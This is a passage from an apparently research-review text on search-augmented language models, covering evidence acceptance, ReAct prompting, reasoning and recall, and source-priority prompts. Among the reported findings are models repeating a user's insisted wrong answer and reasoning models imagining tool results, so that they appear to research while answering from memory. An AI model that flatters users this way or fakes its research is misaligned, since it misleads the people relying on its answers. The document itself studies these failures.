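To isolate acceptance, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tool and put the evidence in the input. They tested four open-weight models on 709 questions, giving each model only the questions it had got wrong closed-book. The evidence was up to 3,000 words from documents that annotators had marked as relevant, and it always included a passage with the answer. The passages were genuine, unlike the altered ones in entity-substitution tests, so a model should accept them.

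In one condition, the model's earlier turn in the conversation read "The answer is", followed by its own wrong answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows accuracy with the same passages in every condition (a few of the figures follow from the counts of answers gained and lost):

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident wrong answer from the model | User insists on the wrong answer |
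|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the four models corrected more than 90% of their own errors, even after stating the wrong answer confidently, and the prompt had no special rule about which source to prefer. This is strong evidence that access is enough for these models once the right text is in the input. Real search results are harder to use because they mix the useful passages with many others.

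Nemotron is the exception. Of the 383 questions it answered correctly with no earlier answer in view, it went back to its wrong answer on 82 when that answer appeared as its own confident statement, and on 166 when the user insisted on it. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of all its responses after the confident statement, but in only 7.5% after a version that called the answer a best guess and admitted doubt.

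The user's insistence affected gpt-oss-120b differently. In 67 cases it stopped answering correctly, but it repeated the user's wrong answer in only 19 of them and declined to answer in 34. Declining may have been its way of refusing to confirm the user's claim, which the passages didn't support, but the user still didn't get the correct answer.

An earlier wrong answer had much more influence when the evidence was missing. Some passages were on the right topic but contained neither the correct answer nor the wrong one. With these passages, 81.8% of the answers that the four models committed to after the confident statement repeated the wrong answer, compared with 9.2% when the passages contained the correct answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions when it saw no earlier answer, but it gave the wrong answer to 160 of them when it saw the confident statement.

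The search runs show a similar pattern. With the wrong answer in the conversation, Qwen3.5 repeated it on 10 of 100 questions and Nemotron on 21. Nemotron's searches returned no gold page in any of those 21 cases. Qwen3.5's searches returned a gold page in eight of its 10 cases, but it opened the page in only three. From the final answers alone, all 31 cases would look like a model keeping its belief despite contrary evidence, but in most of them the model had never opened a page that contradicted the wrong answer.

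Scoring can create the same illusion. In one of the team's side experiments, a small model scored 154 out of 400 without a wrong suggestion and 0 out of 400 with one. The prompt had asked for a source tag, which the scoring program treated as part of the answer, and the model happened to add the tag more often after a wrong suggestion. Once the researchers deleted the tags, all 800 answers were marked correct.

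### Stopping with the answer in hand

In the last search experiment, Pagadala and colleagues placed the decisive passages in the agent's input before it began, and the agent could still search. Other runs began with neutral passages that didn't settle the question. The decisive passages raised accuracy by 51.0 points more than the neutral ones for Qwen3.5 (interval 35.4 to 66.0) and by 22.4 points more for Nemotron (interval 7.7 to 40.0). They also raised accuracy by 34.7 and 18.0 points more, respectively, than placing the gold page first in the search results, although Nemotron's interval for that comparison extends down to zero.

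Qwen3.5 answered 44 of 50 episodes correctly and searched about half as much as in the other conditions. Nemotron answered only 21 of 52 correctly, and disbelief doesn't explain most of its failures. In 19 of its 51 completed episodes, it searched until it ran out of rounds and then returned no answer, even when the researchers removed the tool and asked for one. When it gave an answer the scoring program could read, it was right 21 times out of 26. With the same passages and questions but no search tool, Nemotron had been right 89% of the time. For this model, the option to keep searching seems to have prevented more correct answers than any attachment to its earlier answer did.

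The settings may have made this worse. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and capped most replies at 4,096 tokens, so a normally configured Nemotron might stop sooner. They also ran each condition only once per question, on 25 or 26 questions chosen because each had a clear, decisive passage. The main contrasts are large enough to hold despite these limits, but the exact percentages for opening pages and failing to finish are much less certain.

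### Which failures an instruction could repair

An instruction to trust the evidence could help when the right passage is in the input and the model answers from its earlier belief anyway. Nemotron is the clearest example, losing 16 points after its own confident answer and 33 after the user insists. Gpt-oss-120b might also recover some of the answers it withheld. Qwen3.5 and Gemma have little to recover, at most about three and a half points even when the user insists.

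Pagadala and colleagues tried something close to such an instruction on nine questions, telling models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence. Nemotron's correct answers fell from 31 of 72 to 29, its repeats of the wrong answer fell from 12 to 10, and its refusals rose from 2 to 13. All of those repeats came from runs with neutral passages. With decisive passages, no model had repeated the wrong answer even under the ordinary prompt, so the instruction had no repeats to correct and the test couldn't show much. The researchers didn't test the instruction on the larger set, where Nemotron often ignored a passage that contained the answer.

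The same instruction can't supply a page that the agent never searched for, found or opened. If the agent skips the search, it needs a rule about when to search, or an outside program like Bronder's that checks for missing evidence. If it searches but doesn't find the page, it needs better queries. If it finds the page but doesn't open it, it needs better previews or a system that puts the relevant passage directly into the input. If it keeps searching, it needs a limit that forces an answer while it can still give one.

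Telling a model in general terms to think again rarely fixes these failures. When Liang and colleagues resumed failed searches by the model Kimi-K2.6 with a message telling it to reconsider its approach carefully, 5.6% succeeded. Restarting from scratch worked for 9.4%, and giving the model a specific diagnosis of its mistake, written with GPT-5.5, worked for 17.4%.

In 32.7% of the news errors, the chatbot answered from a different source. Telling it to trust the evidence could even be harmful in these cases, because it had already relied on a source that didn't fit the question. It needed to check whether the source covered the same place, period and group of people as the question.

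It is uncertain how much of this applies to the strongest commercial models. The experiments that controlled each step used open-weight models, and the search interventions covered only two of those models. The news study tested commercial chatbots, which also lacked the right source far more often than they contradicted it.

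## Does alternating reasoning and search make the tool more useful?

When a search agent fails to find the right page, the cause is often bad queries. The agent might write better ones if it first worked out what it still needed to know. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built the prompt format in *ReAct* on this idea, and the format has since become a standard way to run an agent. Their experiments separate the effect of having a search tool from the effect of reasoning about how to use it.

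### Thought, action, observation

A ReAct agent repeats three steps. The model first writes a thought, which is free text about the information it has so far and what to do next. It then writes an action, which is a call to a tool, and receives the result as an observation.

Writing a thought only adds text to the model's input and doesn't retrieve anything. So a thought can help only by improving what the model writes after it, such as the next query or the final answer.

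For factual questions, the model had three actions, all on Wikipedia:

- **search[entity]** returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar page names if no such page exists.
- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser.
- **finish[answer]** submits the answer.

Yao and colleagues deliberately made this tool weaker than the retrieval systems of the time, so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page. They tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and gave it a few worked examples in the prompt (six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER). One of these asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into:

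1. The first thought makes a plan, which is to look up the orogeny, find out where its eastern sector extends, and then find the elevation there. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns an introduction.
2. The next thought notes that the introduction doesn't mention the eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence naming the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
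4. The model decides that it needs the American one. A search for "High Plains (United States)" returns a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The model submits that range.

### The tool with and without reasoning

To find out which parts of the format matter, Yao and colleagues deleted parts of these examples. Without the thoughts, what remains is a prompt called Act, which shows the model how to search but not how to reason. Without the actions and observations, it is a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, which shows reasoning but no search. Without any of the three, it is a Standard prompt with only questions and answers. The same model scored as follows:

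| Prompt | Reasoning | Search | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| CoT | yes | no | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Act | no | yes | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4% | 60.9% |

Search alone lowered the HotpotQA score by 3.0 points and raised the FEVER score by 1.8. When the model also reasoned, adding search lowered the HotpotQA score by 2.0 points and raised the FEVER score by 4.6. Reasoning therefore made the tool more useful by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 2.8 on FEVER, although the model still did better on HotpotQA without the tool.

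Differences this small could be partly luck. A score near 28% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. In an appendix to the paper, ReAct with PaLM-540B scores 29.4% on a 500-question sample of HotpotQA, 2 points higher than in the table. That difference is larger than the one between ReAct and Act.

The HotpotQA score also counts some correct answers as wrong. One question is about the size of a hotel that had grown since the answer key was written. Standard and CoT gave wrong answers from memory. Act failed even with access to the live page, while ReAct found the current figure, which didn't match the key.

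The format is hard for a model to use. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct performed worst of the four prompts on HotpotQA until the researchers trained the models on examples of it.

### Switching between memory and search

The best scores came from combining ReAct with a stronger way of answering from memory, called self-consistency. The model writes 21 separate chains of thought, with some randomness, and the most common answer wins. This scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on FEVER with no search. Yao and colleagues tried two rules for switching between the methods:

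- **Search first.** Run ReAct. If it hasn't submitted an answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, use the vote from memory. This scored 35.1% and 62.0%.
- **Memory first.** Take the vote. If the most common answer gets less than half of the votes, run ReAct instead. This scored 34.2% and 64.6%.

The best result on HotpotQA is 7.7 points above ReAct alone, but only 1.7 points above the vote from memory. Most of the 7.7-point gain therefore comes from letting the model answer from memory more effectively. Search contributes more on FEVER, where the best result is 4.2 points above the vote.

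The memory-first rule treats disagreement among the 21 answers as a sign that the model lacks the answer. Kale's simulation similarly allowed a search only when the model's stated confidence was low. The memory-first rule works poorly for facts that have changed. A model trained before July 2026 might name Keir Starmer as prime minister in all 21 answers, so the rule wouldn't run a search.

### What went wrong

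Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA attempts, 50 right and 50 wrong from each of ReAct and CoT. They sorted the wrong ones by cause:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

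Search removed the most common cause of failure, but others took its place. ReAct often repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspect it got stuck because the model always wrote the most likely next word. They also think the fixed format made its reasoning less flexible. Even so, fewer of its correct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning (6%, compared with 14% for CoT).

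The audit has no category for a model that reads the correct fact and answers from memory anyway, so such cases would have to count as faulty reasoning or invented facts. None of ReAct's failures were classed as invented facts, which suggests that PaLM rarely gave a false answer from memory after reading the correct one. But the researchers hadn't chosen questions on which PaLM's memory and Wikipedia disagreed.

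The prompt also only sets the order of work and doesn't tell the model which source to believe when sources disagree. Its HotpotQA examples take most of their facts from Wikipedia, so a model might learn to do the same, but none of them shows a page contradicting what the model thought. In one example, the question is whether *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture* is a documentary about Finnish rock groups. The model finds that the first is about an American politician and picks the second by elimination, without looking it up.

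Recent versions of the prompt also focus on the order of steps. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026), for example, requires exactly one thought and one action in each response and forbids planning several steps ahead.

### The comparison on newer models

Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, reran most of these prompts on two newer models, though without Act. They added MuSiQue's chained questions:

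| Model and prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CoT | 34.4% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReAct | 36.2% | 64.8% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoT | 36.0% | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReAct | 37.0% | 47.0% | 33.0% |

Wu and Cardie's gains on MuSiQue are far larger than the best that Jacovi and colleagues found there with Google Search, in large part because the tool made the evidence easier to find. Search with reasoning helps a great deal when, as in Wu and Cardie's test, each question comes with 20 paragraphs that include the relevant ones, and the agent only has to request them by title.

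Claude's fall of 22.6 points on FEVER is harder to explain. The paper says that Claude answered 100 questions, but a single run on 100 questions can't produce a score of 69.6%, so the CoT run probably used a larger set. The difference in question sets alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Claude may have chosen "not enough information" whenever the short Wikipedia extracts didn't settle a claim. Having Claude criticise and revise its ReAct answers brought the score back to 69.0%, so it could apparently do much better than its first answers suggested.

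Wu and Cardie's own method runs two ReAct agents and has a model judge their work. It had the highest score on every test, including 74.0% on FEVER with GPT-4o-mini. The second agent helps mainly when it disagrees with the first. When exactly one agent was right, the judge picked the right answer in 128 of 148 cases. When both gave the same wrong answer, the judge corrected them in one of 203 cases, although its instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge if the evidence failed.

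Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, compared ReAct with Act, which Wu and Cardie had not done. On 55 HotpotQA questions, removing the thoughts raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 17 right answers to 24. Llama 3.1 70B gained two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained one, while DeepSeek-R1 lost two. Across the four models, Act got 81 answers right and ReAct got 73. The sample is too small to show that written thoughts do harm, but the results show no sign of the benefit that Yao and colleagues found.

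DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, trained to think at length before they answer. They still think when the thoughts are removed from the prompt, so the change may only remove a second round of thinking. Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes planned several actions ahead and imagined the results instead of running the tool. An agent that does this can appear to be researching a question while it answers from memory.

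The distinction between ReAct and ordinary tool use has since become less clear. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes how early ReAct agents wrote their actions as plain text, whereas its own agents write a visible plan and then a structured tool call. Some developers now train models to alternate between reasoning and tool use, as MiniMax describes in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Such a model can reason between searches without being shown how, so an Act prompt no longer tests search without reasoning.

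### Reasoning improves memory too

Reasoning can raise an agent's score by helping the model recall facts, even if its searches don't improve. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off, without a search tool, on mostly simple questions that need a single fact. All three recalled more facts with reasoning on, and reasoning didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

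The researchers found two causes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple template-based questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. Performance fell again when the filler was very long.

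In one case, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also gave the correct year with the repeated filler sentence. In a ReAct agent, that improvement would look like the result of a well-planned search.

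The other cause is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs. Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it first listed the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from such lists, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than filler text of similar length.

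Recall of this kind can also mislead. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts the researchers checked in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. If an agent recalls a false fact before a search, that fact also becomes part of its input and may affect the next query.

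A fair test of search must therefore give the model the same chance to reason with and without the tool. Yao and colleagues' comparison of CoT with ReAct roughly does this. If we compared Standard with ReAct instead, we would credit the tool with whatever reasoning adds to recall. Zhou and colleagues' test has no condition without search, so we can't tell from it whether thoughts changed the value of the tool or only the model's recall.

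*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) varies reasoning and evidence separately, using supplied text instead of a search tool. Turning reasoning on raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points with no added text, by 7 to 8 points with helpful text, and by only 2 to 3 points with misleading text. It raised a Hunyuan model's accuracy by 13.0 points with no added text but lowered it with two misleading texts. Reasoning and good evidence fix some of the same errors, and reasoning offers little protection against bad evidence.

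Extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve the search either. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested models on a related task, finding the right tools in a large collection. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning didn't improve their overall results, and models that weren't specifically trained for the task often just paraphrased the request in their thoughts.

### Planning before searching

An agent can also do its reasoning before the first search. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared ReAct with two other scaffolds (the programs and prompts that organise an agent's work). In one, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. In the other, the model acts as a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress. Starace tested five models, with their built-in reasoning turned off, on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that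 involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. With those attempts counted as wrong, the largest gap between scaffolds was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. ReAct made the most tool calls on that level, averaging 22.0 per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the three roles and 6.4 for the advance plan.

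The ReAct agents had to operate a web browser page by page, while the others had a search tool, so these figures don't show that alternating is a bad way to search. Only the two newer scaffolds had identical tools, and neither was better for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder level with an advance plan and 75.2% with the three roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier level with an advance plan, far worse than with either alternative.

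Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, went further and tried to keep the model's memory out of the answer. Their system divides the work among four components:

1. A planner turns the question into a list of facts to find and steps for combining them. Its instructions forbid it to answer the question.
2. A search program runs each request on Google, filling in earlier results where a request depends on them.
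3. An extractor pulls a short answer out of each set of results, using nothing else.
4. An aggregator writes the final answer from those extracted facts alone, or states what is missing.

In an example plan for answering "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the first step is to look up the CEO and check whether it is Musk. The next steps are to find his start date and today's date, then calculate the difference. A model that relied on its memory could easily skip the check and give a length of time even if Musk no longer held the job.

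The researchers tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions chosen because strong models with search repeatedly failed them. Qwen answered 2 correctly with reasoning and no search, 7 with the four components, and 12 when the planner had been trained on example plans. Allowing the untrained planner to reason at length lowered the score from 7 to 4, because it often produced unusable plans or repeated itself.

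One question asks for the age of the youngest chess grandmaster, and the expected answer is the current age of the youngest person ever to earn the title. Without search, Qwen went back and forth between Magnus Carlsen, Sergey Karjakin and others for more than four minutes and never answered. With the untrained planner, the system looked up the record holder, Abhimanyu Mishra, then his date of birth and the current date, and correctly answered 16.

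Unlike ReAct, this system has a rule that the extractor and the aggregator must rely on the retrieved text and ignore what the model already knows. However, both are the same Qwen model with different instructions, so the model can still draw on what it knows, and the rule works only if the model obeys it. Every version with search also had the rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase from 2 right answers to 7 came from the search results, the planning or the rule.

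## Can a prompt make a model put evidence above its own beliefs?

To measure the effect of a rule like Kietkajornrit and colleagues' alone, researchers keep the question and the passage fixed and change only the rest of the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, using a GPT-3.5 model that had trouble using new information. When given a passage that named Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter, the model answered "Jack Dorsey".

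### Asking for Bob's opinion

The main test used passages from Natural Questions in which the researchers had swapped the answer for a false one, as Longpre and colleagues had done. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. One altered passage describes the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, with a performer called Bosco in place of Lady Gaga. The prompts present it in four ways:

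- The base prompt is the passage followed by the question of who performed the show.
- The attributed prompt adds "based on the given text" to the end of the question.
- The instructed prompt opens with a command, "read the given information and answer the corresponding question". A program chose this wording by having a model write candidates and testing them on sample questions.
- The opinion prompt puts the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said", and asks who performed the show "in Bob's opinion".

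GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to all of these except the opinion prompt, which got "Bosco".

Zhou and colleagues based the idea on how people answer questions. A person can often answer a factual question from memory, but has to read Bob's words to learn what Bob thinks. But the opinion form may work because it changes the question. A model can treat Lady Gaga as the real performer and still correctly report that Bob thinks it was Bosco. In that case, the prompt removes the conflict between the model's memory and the passage without making the model trust the passage over its memory.

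The researchers also varied the demonstrations, the solved examples that come before the question. In an ordinary demonstration the passage is true, so a model could have produced the answer by reading the passage or from memory. In a counterfactual demonstration, the answer in the passage has been swapped for another and the solution gives the new answer, which a model could produce only by reading. For each test question, a program selected the most similar examples, up to 16 of them.

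The outcome was the memorization ratio, the share of answers that match memory among those that match either memory or the passage:

| Prompt | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instructed | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

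Adding five words to the end of the question halved the ratio, but the examples mattered more than the wording. The base prompt with counterfactual demonstrations (7.0%) did better than the most elaborate wording without demonstrations (9.1%), and ordinary demonstrations made every prompt worse. Adding a few true question-and-answer pairs to show the model how to read may therefore teach it that it can answer without reading.

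Llama-2-7B-chat's ratio also fell, from 44.6% to 5.2%. On another task, identifying how two people or organisations in a sentence are related, GPT-3.5's ratio fell less, from 22.5% to 11.6%.

### Obedience or accuracy

In this test, the memorized answer is the true one. In the same runs, the model gave the true answer 32.1% of the time with the base prompt and no demonstrations, but 2.8% of the time with the most "faithful" combination. The rate of false answers rose from 59.0% to 90.9%. A falling memorization ratio shows that the model is following the text, which here meant giving a false answer.

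Zhou and colleagues state openly that they assume the passage is reliable. Their design is defensible because a planted falsehood can stand in for a fact that has changed since training. If a model learned about Jack Dorsey, a true passage about Musk conflicts with its training just as a false one about Bosco does. For some tasks, such as extracting what a contract says, the model should follow the text whatever it remembers.

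They also ran two checks for side effects. In one, they repeated the test with the original, true passages. The share of responses containing the right answer went from 92.1% with the base prompt to 90.5% with opinion plus instruction, so asking for Bob's opinion did little harm when Bob was right. But the model could already answer these questions from memory, so the check could detect harm but couldn't show whether the prompt corrects a model's wrong beliefs, which matters most to someone adding a search tool.

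The other check tested abstention with 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news. Each came with a few retrieved documents and an added option, "I don't know", which counted as correct when the documents didn't contain the answer. With the base prompt, GPT-3.5 chose that option on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. With the opinion plus instruction prompt, it did so on 87.8% and still got every answerable question right. With demonstrations added, the same prompt brought Llama-2-7B-chat to 91.8% on the unanswerable questions, but its score on the answerable ones fell from 88.7% to 43.5%.

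Better abstention is a benefit because a model that stops guessing from stale memory makes fewer false statements, but it is still a kind of obedience. In one of the researchers' examples, the passage includes only the fact that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the question is whether he founded Microsoft. The answer "yes" counts as an error, though a search engine user would consider it correct.

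### Sorting the evidence by date

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on real questions. Its test set, FreshQA, has 500 questions in four equal groups. The answers never change in the first group, change over several years in the second, and change within about a year in the third. The questions in the fourth group rest on a false premise. One example is which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play.

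Their method, FreshPrompt, contains no rule that evidence outranks memory. It works like this:

1. Send the question, word for word, to Google.
2. Collect the ordinary results, the answer box and the related questions that other people ask, and put each into the same format, with its source, date, title and a snippet of text.
3. Sort everything from oldest to newest, so that the newest evidence sits closest to the question, and keep the last ten items.
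4. Put five demonstrations at the top. Each shows a question, a dated list of evidence, some reasoning about which item is most relevant and current, and an answer.

A model that remembers Keir Starmer as prime minister would see the articles about Andy Burnham last, with later dates on them.

In April 2023, GPT-4 scored 28.6% without search and 75.6% with FreshPrompt under strict marking, which fails a response for any false or outdated statement. Under relaxed marking, which counts only the main answer, the gain shrinks from 47.0 points to 31.4. Most of the gain must come from having search results, since GPT-4's knowledge ended in 2021. A fairer comparison is with SelfAsk, which also gave GPT-4 access to Google and scored 47.8% under strict marking. How a prompt uses a search engine can evidently matter a great deal, although the two methods also retrieved different text.

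Vu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of FreshPrompt with GPT-4 | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method, ten items of evidence | 75.6% |
| One item | 61.4% |
| Five items | 70.6% |
| Fifteen items | 77.6% |
| No answer box or other extra results | 72.4% |
| Snippets only, oldest to newest | 74.8% |
| Snippets only, in Google's order | 74.0% |
| Snippets only, in random order | 72.4% |
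| Fifteen demonstrations instead of five | 74.6% |

The amount of evidence matters most. Sorting the evidence by date beat Google's own ranking by four questions (0.8 points) and a random order by twelve questions. Every version of the prompt includes demonstrations of reasoning about dates, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

Vu and colleagues got mixed results when they added an instruction to check whether the question had a valid premise. It raised GPT-4's score on false-premise questions from 71.0% to 77.4% but lowered its score on valid-premise questions by about 3 points. GPT-3.5 gained 23 points on false-premise questions, but its score on valid-premise ones fell from 62.5% to 27.1%, apparently because it had started to doubt valid premises too.

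More recent results suggest that document order now matters even less, and the search engine much more. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), moving the decisive document among the distractors made no significant difference to accuracy, which stayed between 57.8% and 60.9%. The percentages fit a sample of only 64 questions, so the test could have missed a modest effect. On a separate set of questions, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Given a 34-point gap between search tools, a prompt is unlikely to be the deciding factor. If poor results lower a model's score below what it gets without search, telling it to trust them more is unlikely to help.

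### When the tool and the memory disagree

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, tested whether prompts of this kind also work when the evidence comes from tools rather than passages. They concluded that none of the methods they tried effectively resolves conflicts between a model's memory and its tools. Their tasks were mostly exam questions and mathematics, including school word problems, competition problems and graduate-level science. They asked seven models each question twice, once with an instruction to use only internal memory and once with an instruction to use only external tools, and counted a conflict when the answers differed.

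They then tried three remedies. A vigilance prompt warned the model about possible misinformation, an opinion prompt followed the "Bob said" approach, and a retrieval step added further text from an outside source. All figures are percentages of the test questions:

| Model | Only the tool right | Only memory right | Conflicts | With vigilance prompt | With opinion prompt | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
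| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 9.1 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 8.3 | 11.6 | 26.9 | 22.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Watt 8B | 4.8 | 18.9 | 48.6 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.6 | 33.4 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 1.2 | 38.1 | 83.2 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

(The paper gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its own table average 39.9%.)

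The opinion prompt worked very well on GPT-3.5's passages, but it slightly raised the number of conflicts for two of the three models that had the fewest. Retrieval helped every model, but most of the conflicts remained.

It is unclear how much this counts against source-priority prompts, because the outcome is how often the two answers disagree, so two answers that are wrong in the same way count as a success. The vigilance prompt is also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues describe it in one place as a warning about misinformation, but elsewhere their example is an instruction to defer to the tool, which is close to the opposite advice. A disagreement between a calculator and a model's own arithmetic is also a poor guide to what happens when a news article contradicts an old fact.

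The more useful columns show whether the tool or the model's memory was right. GPT-4o would get 4.5 points more of the questions right by always following the tool than by always following its memory. The same policy would lower Groq-Llama-3 8B's score by 37 points, probably because it used its tools badly. So "prefer the tool" is good advice only for a model that can use the tool well.

When GPT-4o was left to choose between the tool's answer and its own answer from memory, it did only slightly better than chance. Its final answer was wrong 41.9% of the time when only the tool had been right and 41.7% of the time when only memory had been right.

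### How well current models follow a ranking

Newer models follow an explicit rule far more closely than GPT-3.5 did, at least when the question is simple. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models a document containing a false statement and told them to answer only from the document. The models gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time, and none ever gave the correct answer.

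A prompt can also change a model's answer while leaving its reasoning almost the same. Jeripity Venkata compared the reasoning a model wrote when two different prompts led it to opposite answers to the same question. These pairs scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that Tsutomu Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a famous comet and also teaches the guitar. After one prompt it accepted a source's claim that he was a politician, because there might be another Tsutomu Seki, and after the other it rejected the claim. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed along with its answer.

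A search agent retrieves plenty of irrelevant text, so a rule to always follow the document would be useless. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a more practical rule: use a relevant document even when it conflicts with memory, and otherwise answer from memory. Asked for the capital of France, the models were supposed to answer "Tokyo" if the document said the capital of France is Tokyo, and "Paris" if it said only that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. They gave the expected answer, and correctly named its source when asked, in 92–100% of runs under nearly all conditions. The exception was the smallest model, which often refused to answer when the document was irrelevant.

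Models can report what a sentence says more easily than they can reason from it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise that contradicted their knowledge and asked a yes-or-no question about what followed from it. For example, they told the model that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The models scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they knew, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when it didn't. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't restore its accuracy.

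The premises are absurd, and a model could reasonably doubt how far to take them. But as in the requests where Phukan and colleagues hid an outdated fact, the model has to accept one new fact and combine it with many old ones. A model that passes the Tokyo test may fail at this kind of task.

Models can also fail to follow a stated ranking of sources when both sources are in the input. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open models saved notes about a user that conflicted with a developer's written procedures, and told them that the procedures took "absolute precedence". The two stronger models still failed to follow the procedures in 3–10% of runs, and the smallest became less likely to follow them in two of the four kinds of conflict.

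### Wording and accuracy on facts that have changed

A direct test of a source-priority rule would add "prefer the search results" to a current model's prompt, ask about facts that have changed since its training, and compare the number of right answers with and without that line. None of the experiments above does this. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) came closest in *Retrieved but Not Read*, but they varied other parts of the prompt. They collected 225 facts that changed after February 2026, such as football transfers, deaths and drug-label warnings, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and six set-ups of open models on them.

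Search with no ranking rule raised accuracy on true-or-false claims about these facts by 27 to 42 points. Several changes to the wording did much less:

- Asking for sources made no difference. On 50 claims about athletes' clubs, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated club 14 times with an ordinary prompt and 13 times when it also had to cite its sources. The results for two other models were just as flat.
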